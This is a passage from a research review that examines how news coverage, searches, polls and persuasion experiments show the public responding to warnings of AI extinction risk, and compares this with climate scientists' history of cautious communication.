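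*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to a direct count of how often the news covers existential risks from AI. It analyses 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, picked out articles that reported effects of AI, summarised the negative ones and assigned each to one of six categories. Of the 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect, 7.2 percent included existential risks, such as extinction and loss of control. Societal risks, such as job losses and election misinformation, appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, in 32.9 percent. Environmental harms were the least common, at 1.9 percent.

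The 7.2 percent is a share of articles about harm, and it comes to about 2.8 percent of all 42,853 articles. Both figures are approximate. When Allaham and colleagues checked the model against 1,060 effects they had categorised themselves, they judged that it had put nearly 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. They also managed to download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge for access are probably underrepresented. An average over almost three years also would not show any peak in the spring of 2023. But even if the true share were twice as high, existential risk would be a small part of the coverage.

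*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, examined six of these countries using a different list of categories. It found that 20 percent of American articles about harm mentioned AI safety, failures and limitations. This is consistent with the lower figure because the category includes unreliable chatbots as well as human extinction. Left-leaning American outlets mostly wrote about weaknesses, such as how easy it is to break ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning ones concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

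Right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample also mentioned existential risk more often, in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. Yet by September 2026 American liberals had become more worried about extinction and conservatives had not. One side's press coverage is evidently a poor guide to what its voters will fear two years later.

The main figures for 2026 come from CARMA, a company that analyses media coverage for public relations departments. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles that 500 major outlets in 45 markets published between January and June. "AI as an existential threat" is one of 16 common storylines about AI that CARMA tracks, but it was not among the top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race. Coverage became gloomier,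 with risks making up 33 percent of all mentions of risks or opportunities, up from 28 percent in 2025. But the leading risk of 2025, AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight, fell behind cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance.

A company known for its caution can get more news coverage without much of it being about the risks the company worries about most. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), Anthropic's share of the coverage of AI companies rose from 4 percent in 2025 to 17 percent in the first half of 2026. Sanchis attributes the rise to the company's clashes with the US government over export controls and military AI.

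Smaller studies suggest how the subject comes up in newspapers. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, found that journalists emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes another study of three newspapers, which found that comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were common. Both findings can be true if journalists mention the worst case in passing while writing about something else. A simple count gives such a mention the same weight as a long investigation.

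Whether coverage of AI's dangers is growing can also depend on whether it is measured by volume or as a share of AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports of actual and potential harm from AI into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. The OECD notes that these events have recently attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

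None of these content analyses covers the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, when warnings of extinction clearly reached people who do not follow technology news. Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worry in offices and around dinner tables. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described a mother who had just dropped her children off at school when she saw the warnings on social media and stopped in the street. These are anecdotes, and a content analysis of that autumn might find either a lasting change or only a few weeks of heavy coverage.

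### Searches

Search data show what people look up unprompted. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides connected with chatbots. They conclude that people respond more to a tragedy they can imagine in their own family than to a warning about all of humanity.

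That is plausible, but it relies on a single coincidence of timing. The finding also suits the strategy of Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation and want campaigners to mobilise the public through concerns such as jobs and children.

A flat line on a search chart can also hide a real change in interest. Google Trends, the best-known source of search data, shows how popular a term was relative to the highest point on the chart, not how many people searched for it. A term that thousands of people look up can therefore look flat beside one that millions look up. Search interest in existential risk from AI jumped in the spring of 2023 relative to its own history and then fell back, but interest can jump like this and still be very low compared with more popular topics.

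Counts of searches for "AI extinction" can miss interest in the risk, because few people would type that phrase. A worried parent might search for the name of someone in the news, or ask a chatbot. People can also encounter the subject without using a search engine, as they could with Coxon's post on X, which had more than 100 million views.

Nobody appears to have published figures for "AI extinction" since that post. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported in October that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled, while the rest of the world took little notice. Trump uses the phrase as his new name for AI in general, so many of those people may only have wanted to know what he was talking about, and the rise may not reflect growing interest in the danger.

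### What voters rank first

The clearest evidence that voters give the risk low priority is a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, which Jain discussed for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 percent said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

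That leaves about 2 percent of voters who thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two priorities, or roughly 7 percent of everyone who thought it likely. Among the other 73 percent of voters, 5 or 6 percent put AI in their top two. These figures are rough because of rounding, but thinking extinction likely seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

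The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", overstates the result, because someone who ranks the cost of living and health care first and second might rank AI third. The poll also predates the July break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, either of which could have led voters to rank AI higher.

AI is a low priority for the public outside the United States too. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change in importance, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. Yet 57 percent were concerned about how AI would affect jobs, and 60 percent about how it would affect relationships.

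### Open and closed questions

Pollsters can also test how readily a danger comes to mind by asking a question without listing possible answers. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers and researchers checked its work. After adjusting the sample to match the population, they estimated that 9 percent of British adults would name AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, had asked a similar question, and about 7 percent of its American respondents and 11 percent of its Dutch ones named AI.

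In 2023 YouGov had asked Britons a closed version, in which they chose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Open question, 2024 (Rethink Priorities) | Closed list, 2023 (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most people gave three answers to the open question, while YouGov's respondents picked about two on average. The percentages should therefore be lower for the closed list, and for climate change, pandemics and asteroids they are. The figure for AI is almost twice as high. (Nuclear war also did better on the list, but some people had answered the open question with war in general, which Rethink Priorities counted separately.)

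Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons why more people choose AI from a list than name it unprompted. They may not think of AI until they see it listed, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list shows them it is an acceptable answer. In that case, the norms that kept some experts quiet would also be affecting ordinary people. The first reason seems likelier to account for most of the gap, because people were filling in an online form with no interviewer present and so had little to be embarrassed about. A pollster could check by asking people afterwards whether they had thought of AI.

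Limiting people to three answers can also skew comparisons between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI, although the party had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto. They were also less likely to name climate change, so more of them may simply have had an answer left for AI.

### Why worried people may not make it a priority

Discussing the poll, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think a danger stays theoretical until people notice it in their own lives. They cite the finding that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was already unpopular, but polls did not show how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right.

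On this account, opinion could change very quickly after a crisis. The comparison is weaker for extinction than for jobs, because voters who see some people lose their jobs can demand protection for the rest, but nobody would be left to respond to extinction. Voters would have to conclude from a smaller disaster that a larger one was possible.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress in AI feel unreal. They pay less attention to dangers they cannot connect with their own experience.

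The first explanation is not enough by itself. Nuclear war also reminds people of death, yet Britons named it far more often than AI when they were not given a list. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate a similar objection about *The Day After*, a 1983 film that influenced opinion on nuclear weapons. They reply that nuclear bombs had already destroyed two cities and that millions of people still remembered the Second World War. That reply supports the third explanation, which fits the evidence better because people have also seen climate change and pandemics for themselves.

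Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure. Someone who expects AI to take their job may then tell a pollster that unemployment is the most important problem, which would make rankings a poor measure of concern about AI in general. This explanation applies less to fear of extinction, because the usual lists of issues include no other problem that someone with that fear could choose instead.

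Many people who call extinction likely may not firmly believe it. Ticking a box has no consequences, and casual answers would explain why the people in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely had almost the same priorities as everyone else. Fatalism would also explain this, if they thought no government could do anything about the risk, but that is hard to reconcile with the large majorities who want safety rules for AI companies. Asking the same people again a few months later would help show whether their answers were casual, because casual answers tend to change.

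### Whether immediate harms lost attention

The distraction hypothesis requires existential risk to take up enough attention to displace other concerns. At 7 percent of articles about harm, it cannot have displaced much in newspapers as a whole, but it could still have done so at a particular summit or for a particular minister. The burst of interest in spring 2023 allows a rough test. If the hypothesis is right, immediate harms should have received less attention afterwards.

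Talk of existential risk mostly did not distract policymakers from AI's present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, had warned that such talk diverts resources and legislators' attention, yet she called President Biden's executive order of October 2023 "quite comprehensive". Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy technology. The Bletchley summit is better evidence of distraction, because three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk and only one was on democracy, civil rights and fairness.

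Funding for work on AI's current harms also held up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The same month, Ford gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where the critic Alex Hanna works, a new grant worth $550,000 a year, up from $333,000 a year under its previous one. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying when they would spend it. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings.

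Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the spring of 2023 than before, but growing interest in AI as a whole could have hidden a loss of attention to existential risk. One statistical model is meant to remove this effect by holding general interest in AI constant. It estimates how searches for existential risk affected searches for 14 other subjects, people and organisations. Ten of them showed no clear effect. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League went up, while searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" went down. The effects were modest. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), interest in copyright fell by 0.3.

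The two that gained were a critic of extinction warnings and a group whose founder had criticised them, while the two that lost were subjects such critics wanted people to discuss. Journalists looking for an opposing view may have made the critics better known without making readers curious about bias or stolen artwork. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the same time.

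This interpretation is tentative, because copyright covers far more than AI and the model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 could easily have violated that assumption by making people both worry about extinction and wonder about training data. The model's creator, who works in AI governance and is closer to people who worry about existential risk than to their critics, considers the search results weak evidence.

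All these comparisons end in late 2023, and none can show how much attention immediate harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments avoid that problem for individual opinion, but researchers can't randomly assign which governments or foundations hear the warnings.

In 2025 the British government dropped bias from the work of its renamed AI Security Institute, while the institute kept its work on severe risks. This seems to fit the hypothesis better. But politicians were saying less about extinction by then, so the warnings are unlikely to have caused the change.

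## What experiments find when people read or hear about extinction

Worry about AI was high in polls taken after the September 2026 warnings, but polls alone cannot show that the warnings caused it. In some studies of extinction messages, researchers choose at random who sees the message so they can test its effect. In others, they only survey the same people before and after they see it, which is weaker evidence.

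The studies also measure different effects. A message can change what people believe, for example by raising their estimate of the chance of extinction from 2 to 5 percent. It can also make them more worried, or lead them to act, such as by signing a petition. A message that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from other harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test the distraction hypothesis. They recruited different participants for each experiment through Prolific, an online research platform, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Three thousand Americans took part in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

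Each person in the three main groups read five headlines, with their opening lines, about their group's subject (existential risks, immediate harms, or benefits), while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not tone.

In Study 1, the researchers asked how likely AI was to cause certain problems "or be capable of causing" them. They later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions. The table shows the difference in answers between people who read the existential headlines and the control group.

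| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would normally pass the 5 percent threshold by chance.

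The headlines made existential risk seem more plausible. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point on the scale while the rest stayed put. In Study 1, the same headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted readers from those harms. However, the control group read nothing, so any alarming news about AI might have had that effect.

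The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Their rating was 0.42 lower, a result that just missed the threshold after the correction. In the larger Study 3, the same rating rose by 0.11. With a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, that rise could easily be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The studies may really differ, since half the participants in Study 2 were British and each rated a single immediate harm instead of several. Still, the evidence for distraction is weak because the effect did not recur in the larger sample.

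The impact ratings may also be too crude to detect a change in priorities. In Study 3, people rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms or AI's benefits. People who had really pictured every human dying would presumably have rated the impact of extinction far above that of an immediate harm such as biased software.

These experiments therefore fail to support the distraction hypothesis, but they do not disprove it. Participants rated each danger separately and never had to choose between them, as a foundation with a fixed budget must. They also read for only a few minutes. Critics worry most about editors, funders and legislators, and Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to study any of those groups. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present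 problems. A closer test would have foundation staff read warnings about either extinction or present harms and then divide a fixed sum among AI projects.

### How far people change their estimates

Other studies have found larger changes in belief, but with weaker designs. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. Participants listed the events most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then read an article or watched a video about the risk and answered again. According to *Paper summary*, the average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. On average, 40 percent of participants ranked AI higher among the causes or named it for the first time. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

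Georgiadis's study had no control group. Participants answered questions about extinction, watched a video about AI causing it, and then answered the same questions again, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Georgiadis did not measure how long the change lasted, though earlier research suggests that about half of such an effect tends to persist.

*AI x-risk in the news* describes the Observatory's second round of tests, in which people rated their concern from 0 to 10. An item from the Economist raised the median answer by more than 2.5 points. The Observatory suggests that people were responding to a source they trust, but the article could also have been better written or more alarming than the others. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same text under different mastheads.

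Kestin and Soares studied a much longer exposure. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match 89 attendees' answers from before and after the event.

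The mean estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, and each median is the midpoint of a range, so the median could only move in jumps.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
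|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' estimates beforehand were similar to everyone else's, so a lower starting point does not explain why theirs rose more. They may have been hearing the arguments for the first time, while people who knew the subject well had already taken them into account. The fall among experts comes from two people and could be due to chance.

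The audience had chosen to come, and 93 percent of the 89 already agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. Without a control group, we can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of social pressure or of answering the same question twice in an evening. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The anonymous polling and Kestin's counterarguments help, but a survey of a random sample by an independent team would be more convincing.

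The weaker effect on people who know the subject also fits a different survey. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, AI experts read texts about AI safety, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell, which they liked best. Their concern rose slightly, but the paper concludes that the data are too weak to show a real effect.

If warnings have the most effect on people new to the arguments, they should change fewer minds as the arguments become familiar. The Observatory counts people as "aware" of the risk if they name AI, robots or computers when asked to list three possible causes of extinction (*24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). By this measure, awareness among Americans rose from 7 percent in its early surveys to 34 percent in its latest (*34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*). The Observatory recruits respondents through Prolific, so the level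 may not match that of the whole country. But the rise suggests that the videos it tested in 2023 might have less effect on a similar audience now.

### Which messages people say would make them act

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative.

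The study used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed respondents four of the messages and asked them to pick the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so the average respondent saw each message three or four times. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling, and scored near zero if they did both about equally often. This method has an advantage over an ordinary poll because respondents can't rate every message as very important.

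Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and even among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth. The messages about children all scored about the same, but those about mental health varied because one very unpopular sentence about an AI therapist lowered the whole theme's score. Each theme had only three messages, so three other sentences about extinction might have done noticeably better or worse.

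The ranking is also relative. Existential risk ranked below strong alternatives, but that doesn't show that it had no effect or put people off. No comparison group went without a message, and respondents were predicting their own behaviour. The winning theme may produce less action than its score suggests, because people in focus groups rarely connected their fears about work with politics and thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few of the messages a campaigner might use.

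This result, like the search data, suits the strategy of Trippenbach and Scala's foundation. Their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. But all four believe that AI could cause human extinction. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved people like them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that the same warnings don't move most people.

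The Social Change Lab ran a similar test in Britain with a stronger design. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology entrepreneur, reports scores of 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. Since the top theme scored exactly 100, the scores probably rate each harm relative to the others rather than give the percentage of readers willing to act.

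Extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so together they are better evidence than either is alone. Jobs ranked first in the United States but well behind the environment in Britain, though the American study, by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested no environmental messages.

The entrepreneur sees the same pattern in real campaigns. About 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, while more than 1,800 signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest and the residents were trying to influence a single local decision. Lawmakers may respond differently from the public. According to the same post, three people at ControlAI used the extinction argument to win public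 support for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians.

### Why extinction messages might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues took their three psychological explanations for the public's lack of response from research on other subjects. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

The first explanation, that people avoid reminders of death, draws on terror management theory. According to this theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, and then play down or reject whatever reminded them. The supporting studies cover topics such as conversations with cancer patients and the effects of advertising.

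Experiments on AI offer little evidence that readers reject messages about extinction. Readers' estimates of the risk rose in Hoes and Gilardi's studies and the Observatory's, whereas rejection should have lowered them or left them unchanged. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, who said that preventing extinction was a priority and deserved far more of society's resources.

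However, none of these studies would detect the simplest kind of avoidance, scrolling past a headline about extinction, because survey participants read what researchers give them. Researchers could test for this by showing people a page of headlines and recording which ones they open.

The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities double every six months, they will double ten times in five years and become 1,024 times as great. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added every six months will predict that they become only 11 times as great. Psychologists have found this mistake even in highly educated people who know about it. But people can accept that a machine might be dangerous without understanding exponential growth. Pandemics also grow exponentially, yet Britons named them as a possible cause of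 extinction four times as often as AI. Researchers could test the explanation by teaching some participants how doubling works before they read a warning, then checking whether those participants become more worried than the others.

The third explanation, lack of personal reference, has better support. It rests on the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. That effect concerns memory, so it is only weak evidence about what leads people to political action. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a more direct test, led by Tabi Ward. Ward and colleagues wrote stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, each in two versions, one following a single victim and the other giving statistics on the scale of the problem. They showed one story each to 1,794 people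 in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured their concern before and after.

Every story raised concern, but the ones about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The victims were strangers, so a danger evidently does not have to affect readers personally to concern them. The most compelling story, about someone poisoned by an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only invented one, while the rest came from news reports. A future disaster can therefore move readers if the writer gives them a person to care about. Someone warning of extinction could describe one family instead of eight billion deaths, although this might frighten readers without giving them any reason to think it could happen.

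The results for messages about weapons of mass destruction support the same conclusion. These messages were also about enormous numbers of deaths, and few Americans have personal experience of such weapons, yet the messages did better than those about existential risk. People may find it easier to imagine a weapon than a loss of control over AI.

People may also reject warnings about extinction from AI because they consider other problems more urgent. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons people gave for rejecting the Statement on AI Risk. The most common, from 36 percent of them, was that other priorities were more important, and many mentioned climate change. People do not always know why they hold an opinion, so these answers do not rule out an unconscious fear of death, but they can be explained without one.

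### Fear, hope and the messenger

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports an experiment by an Oxford master's student on whether warnings work better when they frighten people or give them hope. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about how AI could cause a catastrophe. One article was purely frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one began with fear and ended with hope.

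The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating fell by two thirds. Readers found the article less credible, which probably limited this effect. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

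All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one scored highest, perhaps because it was better at persuading readers that regulation would work, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers' other answers suggest that this belief made people more likely to support regulation, as did fear. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks and to talk about them.

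This is some support for the idea that a warning should tell people what they can do. The support is limited because the study used only one article for each emotion, and the articles could have differed in other ways. The student also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and asks people to treat the results with caution.

The Social Change Lab, by contrast, found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People usually need someone to blame before they get angry. A resident can blame a company for a higher electricity bill, but superintelligence does not exist yet, so it has harmed nobody. That may be another reason environmental harms did so well in the British trial and extinction did so badly.

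Having an event to point to may matter more than who gives the warning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups in which people rated a script as they heard it. The July script relied on AI executives' warnings, which left conservatives unconvinced. The August script described the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed possible to them.

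Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and the scripts differed in other ways too. The August script, for example, admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. They still took the danger seriously, although critics often use the comparison with films to dismiss the subject.

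The most successful script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the break-in, catastrophe and finally specific regulations. This order may explain why extinction was persuasive here even though it can do so badly in tests that compare single messages. People may reject it as an opening claim but accept it after hearing about problems they already recognise. A randomised experiment could test this by changing only the order.

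An experiment on AI's environmental effects, rather than extinction, shows that framing can affect support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested positive and negative messages about these effects on 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made people more optimistic about the effects and less supportive of regulation. A similar experiment on extinction could keep the wording of a warning the same and change only the speaker, to find out how people react when executives warn them about their own companies' products. Researchers could also vary the number in a warning, giving some people Evan Hubinger's 10 percent, others 1 percent and others no figure.

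### From belief to action

An experiment on schooling shows most clearly that people can change their beliefs about AI and their support for a policy without changing their behaviour. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports on 993 people who at first thought that AI tools improved children's quantitative skills. The researchers told about half of them that AI could erode those skills. On average, this group came to expect that unrestricted use would do harm in the long run. Their support for collective restrictions rose, but their demand for the tools did not fall.

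It is reasonable for the information to change people's beliefs but not their demand for the tools. A parent may think that every child would be better off without the tools and still not want their own child to be the only one in the class without them. The researchers would have judged the information useless if they had measured only demand, and a great success if they had measured only belief.

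Something similar could happen with extinction. A worried person has little reason to give up a chatbot, because doing so does almost nothing to reduce the risk, but may still want a government to set rules for everyone. Support for regulation is therefore a fairer test of a warning than personal behaviour, though it is also easy to express in a survey. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, describes a pilot study in which 100 people read a short explanation of AI risk and then reported more concern and more support for regulation. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concludes that opinion is easy to influence. But people who tell a researcher they are more concerned may forget the subject within days.

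Some actions also take more effort than others. More than a quarter of the people in the Social Change Lab's trial had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but signing took little effort, and it is unclear from the overall figure how many of the signatories had read about extinction. Attending a protest takes an afternoon, and changing one's vote may mean giving up something else one wants. To find out whether a warning can get people to do that much, researchers would have to ask the same participants months later what they had done. They could check the answers against donations to campaign groups and membership figures, which Trippenbach and colleagues recommend tracking.

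## What climate communication suggests, and where the comparison fails

Experiments on AI warnings are recent, and most measure what people think within minutes of reading one. Climate scientists have been warning the public for about four decades, which is long enough for researchers to compare some warnings with what happened and test many ways of phrasing them.

### How climate scientists handled alarming findings

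Some climate scientists think their colleagues understate the dangers, although critics often accuse the field of exaggerating. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007), a NASA climate scientist, recalled a challenge from a lawyer during a lawsuit that carmakers had brought against California's air regulator. The lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He could not think of one, although the experts he spoke to in private seemed deeply worried about the ice sheets.

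The climate scientist James Hansen used the term "scientific reticence" for scientists' tendency to understate alarming findings or avoid studying worst cases. He thought journals and funders encouraged it. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. After Hansen published his own paper on the effects of fossil fuels in 1981, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research. These are one man's recollections, and he admitted he could not prove that reticence existed.

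His main example was the 2007 report of the IPCC, the international panel of climate experts. It projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century. That range left out rapid changes in ice sheet flow, because the panel did not think it knew enough to estimate them. Many newspapers ignored the caveat and reported that the forecast had fallen.

Hansen calculated what would happen if the ice sheets added 1 centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that amount doubled every decade. After nine decades they would have added 511 centimetres (1 + 2 + 4 and so on up to 256), compared with 9 at a constant rate. He said he could not prove that the doubling time was right. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise by 2100 under very high emissions at roughly 0.6 to 1 metre. This was well above its earlier range, which had been too low, but far below Hansen's five metres, which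 may have been much too high.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) looked for a wider pattern across studies that had compared IPCC projections with later observations.

| Subject | IPCC projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and sea level (1990 report) | Central estimates for both | Both rose less than projected |
| Sea level, 1993 to 2006 (2001 report) | Less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year |
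| Temperature, 16 years from 1990 (2001 report) | A range | A rise of 0.33°C, in the upper part of the range |
| Summer Arctic sea ice (2007 report) | Slower melting in every model | A record low in 2007, below the worst case, and another in 2012 |
| Greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost | Left out | An effect that would add to warming |

Apart from its first report, the IPCC had been about right or had underestimated the change. Brysse and colleagues concluded that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for a frightening conclusion than for a reassuring one. They acknowledged that they had evidence on only a small share of all climate predictions, and several of the studies used much the same data. The climate scientist Michael Mann has since helped show that models slightly overestimated the warming of the early 2000s.

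RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, questioned both Hansen and Brysse, arguing that their examples showed a preference for what scientists can quantify over what they can only describe. The IPCC's treatment of the ice sheets fits that explanation well. Whether the cause is this preference or timidity matters less for AI than it might seem, because researchers who prefer what they can model will also say little about extinction, even if they aren't timid.

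A desire to avoid mistakes would not explain why the mistakes were mostly in one direction. Brysse and colleagues think scientists are more afraid of raising a false alarm than of warning too late, and they describe a case that helps to explain this fear. In February 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of ozone-destroying chemicals above the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The rest of the winter was unusually warm, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of creating panic for ideological reasons, and a government scientist implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". NASA decided to issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. A severe ozone hole did open over the Arctic in 2011.

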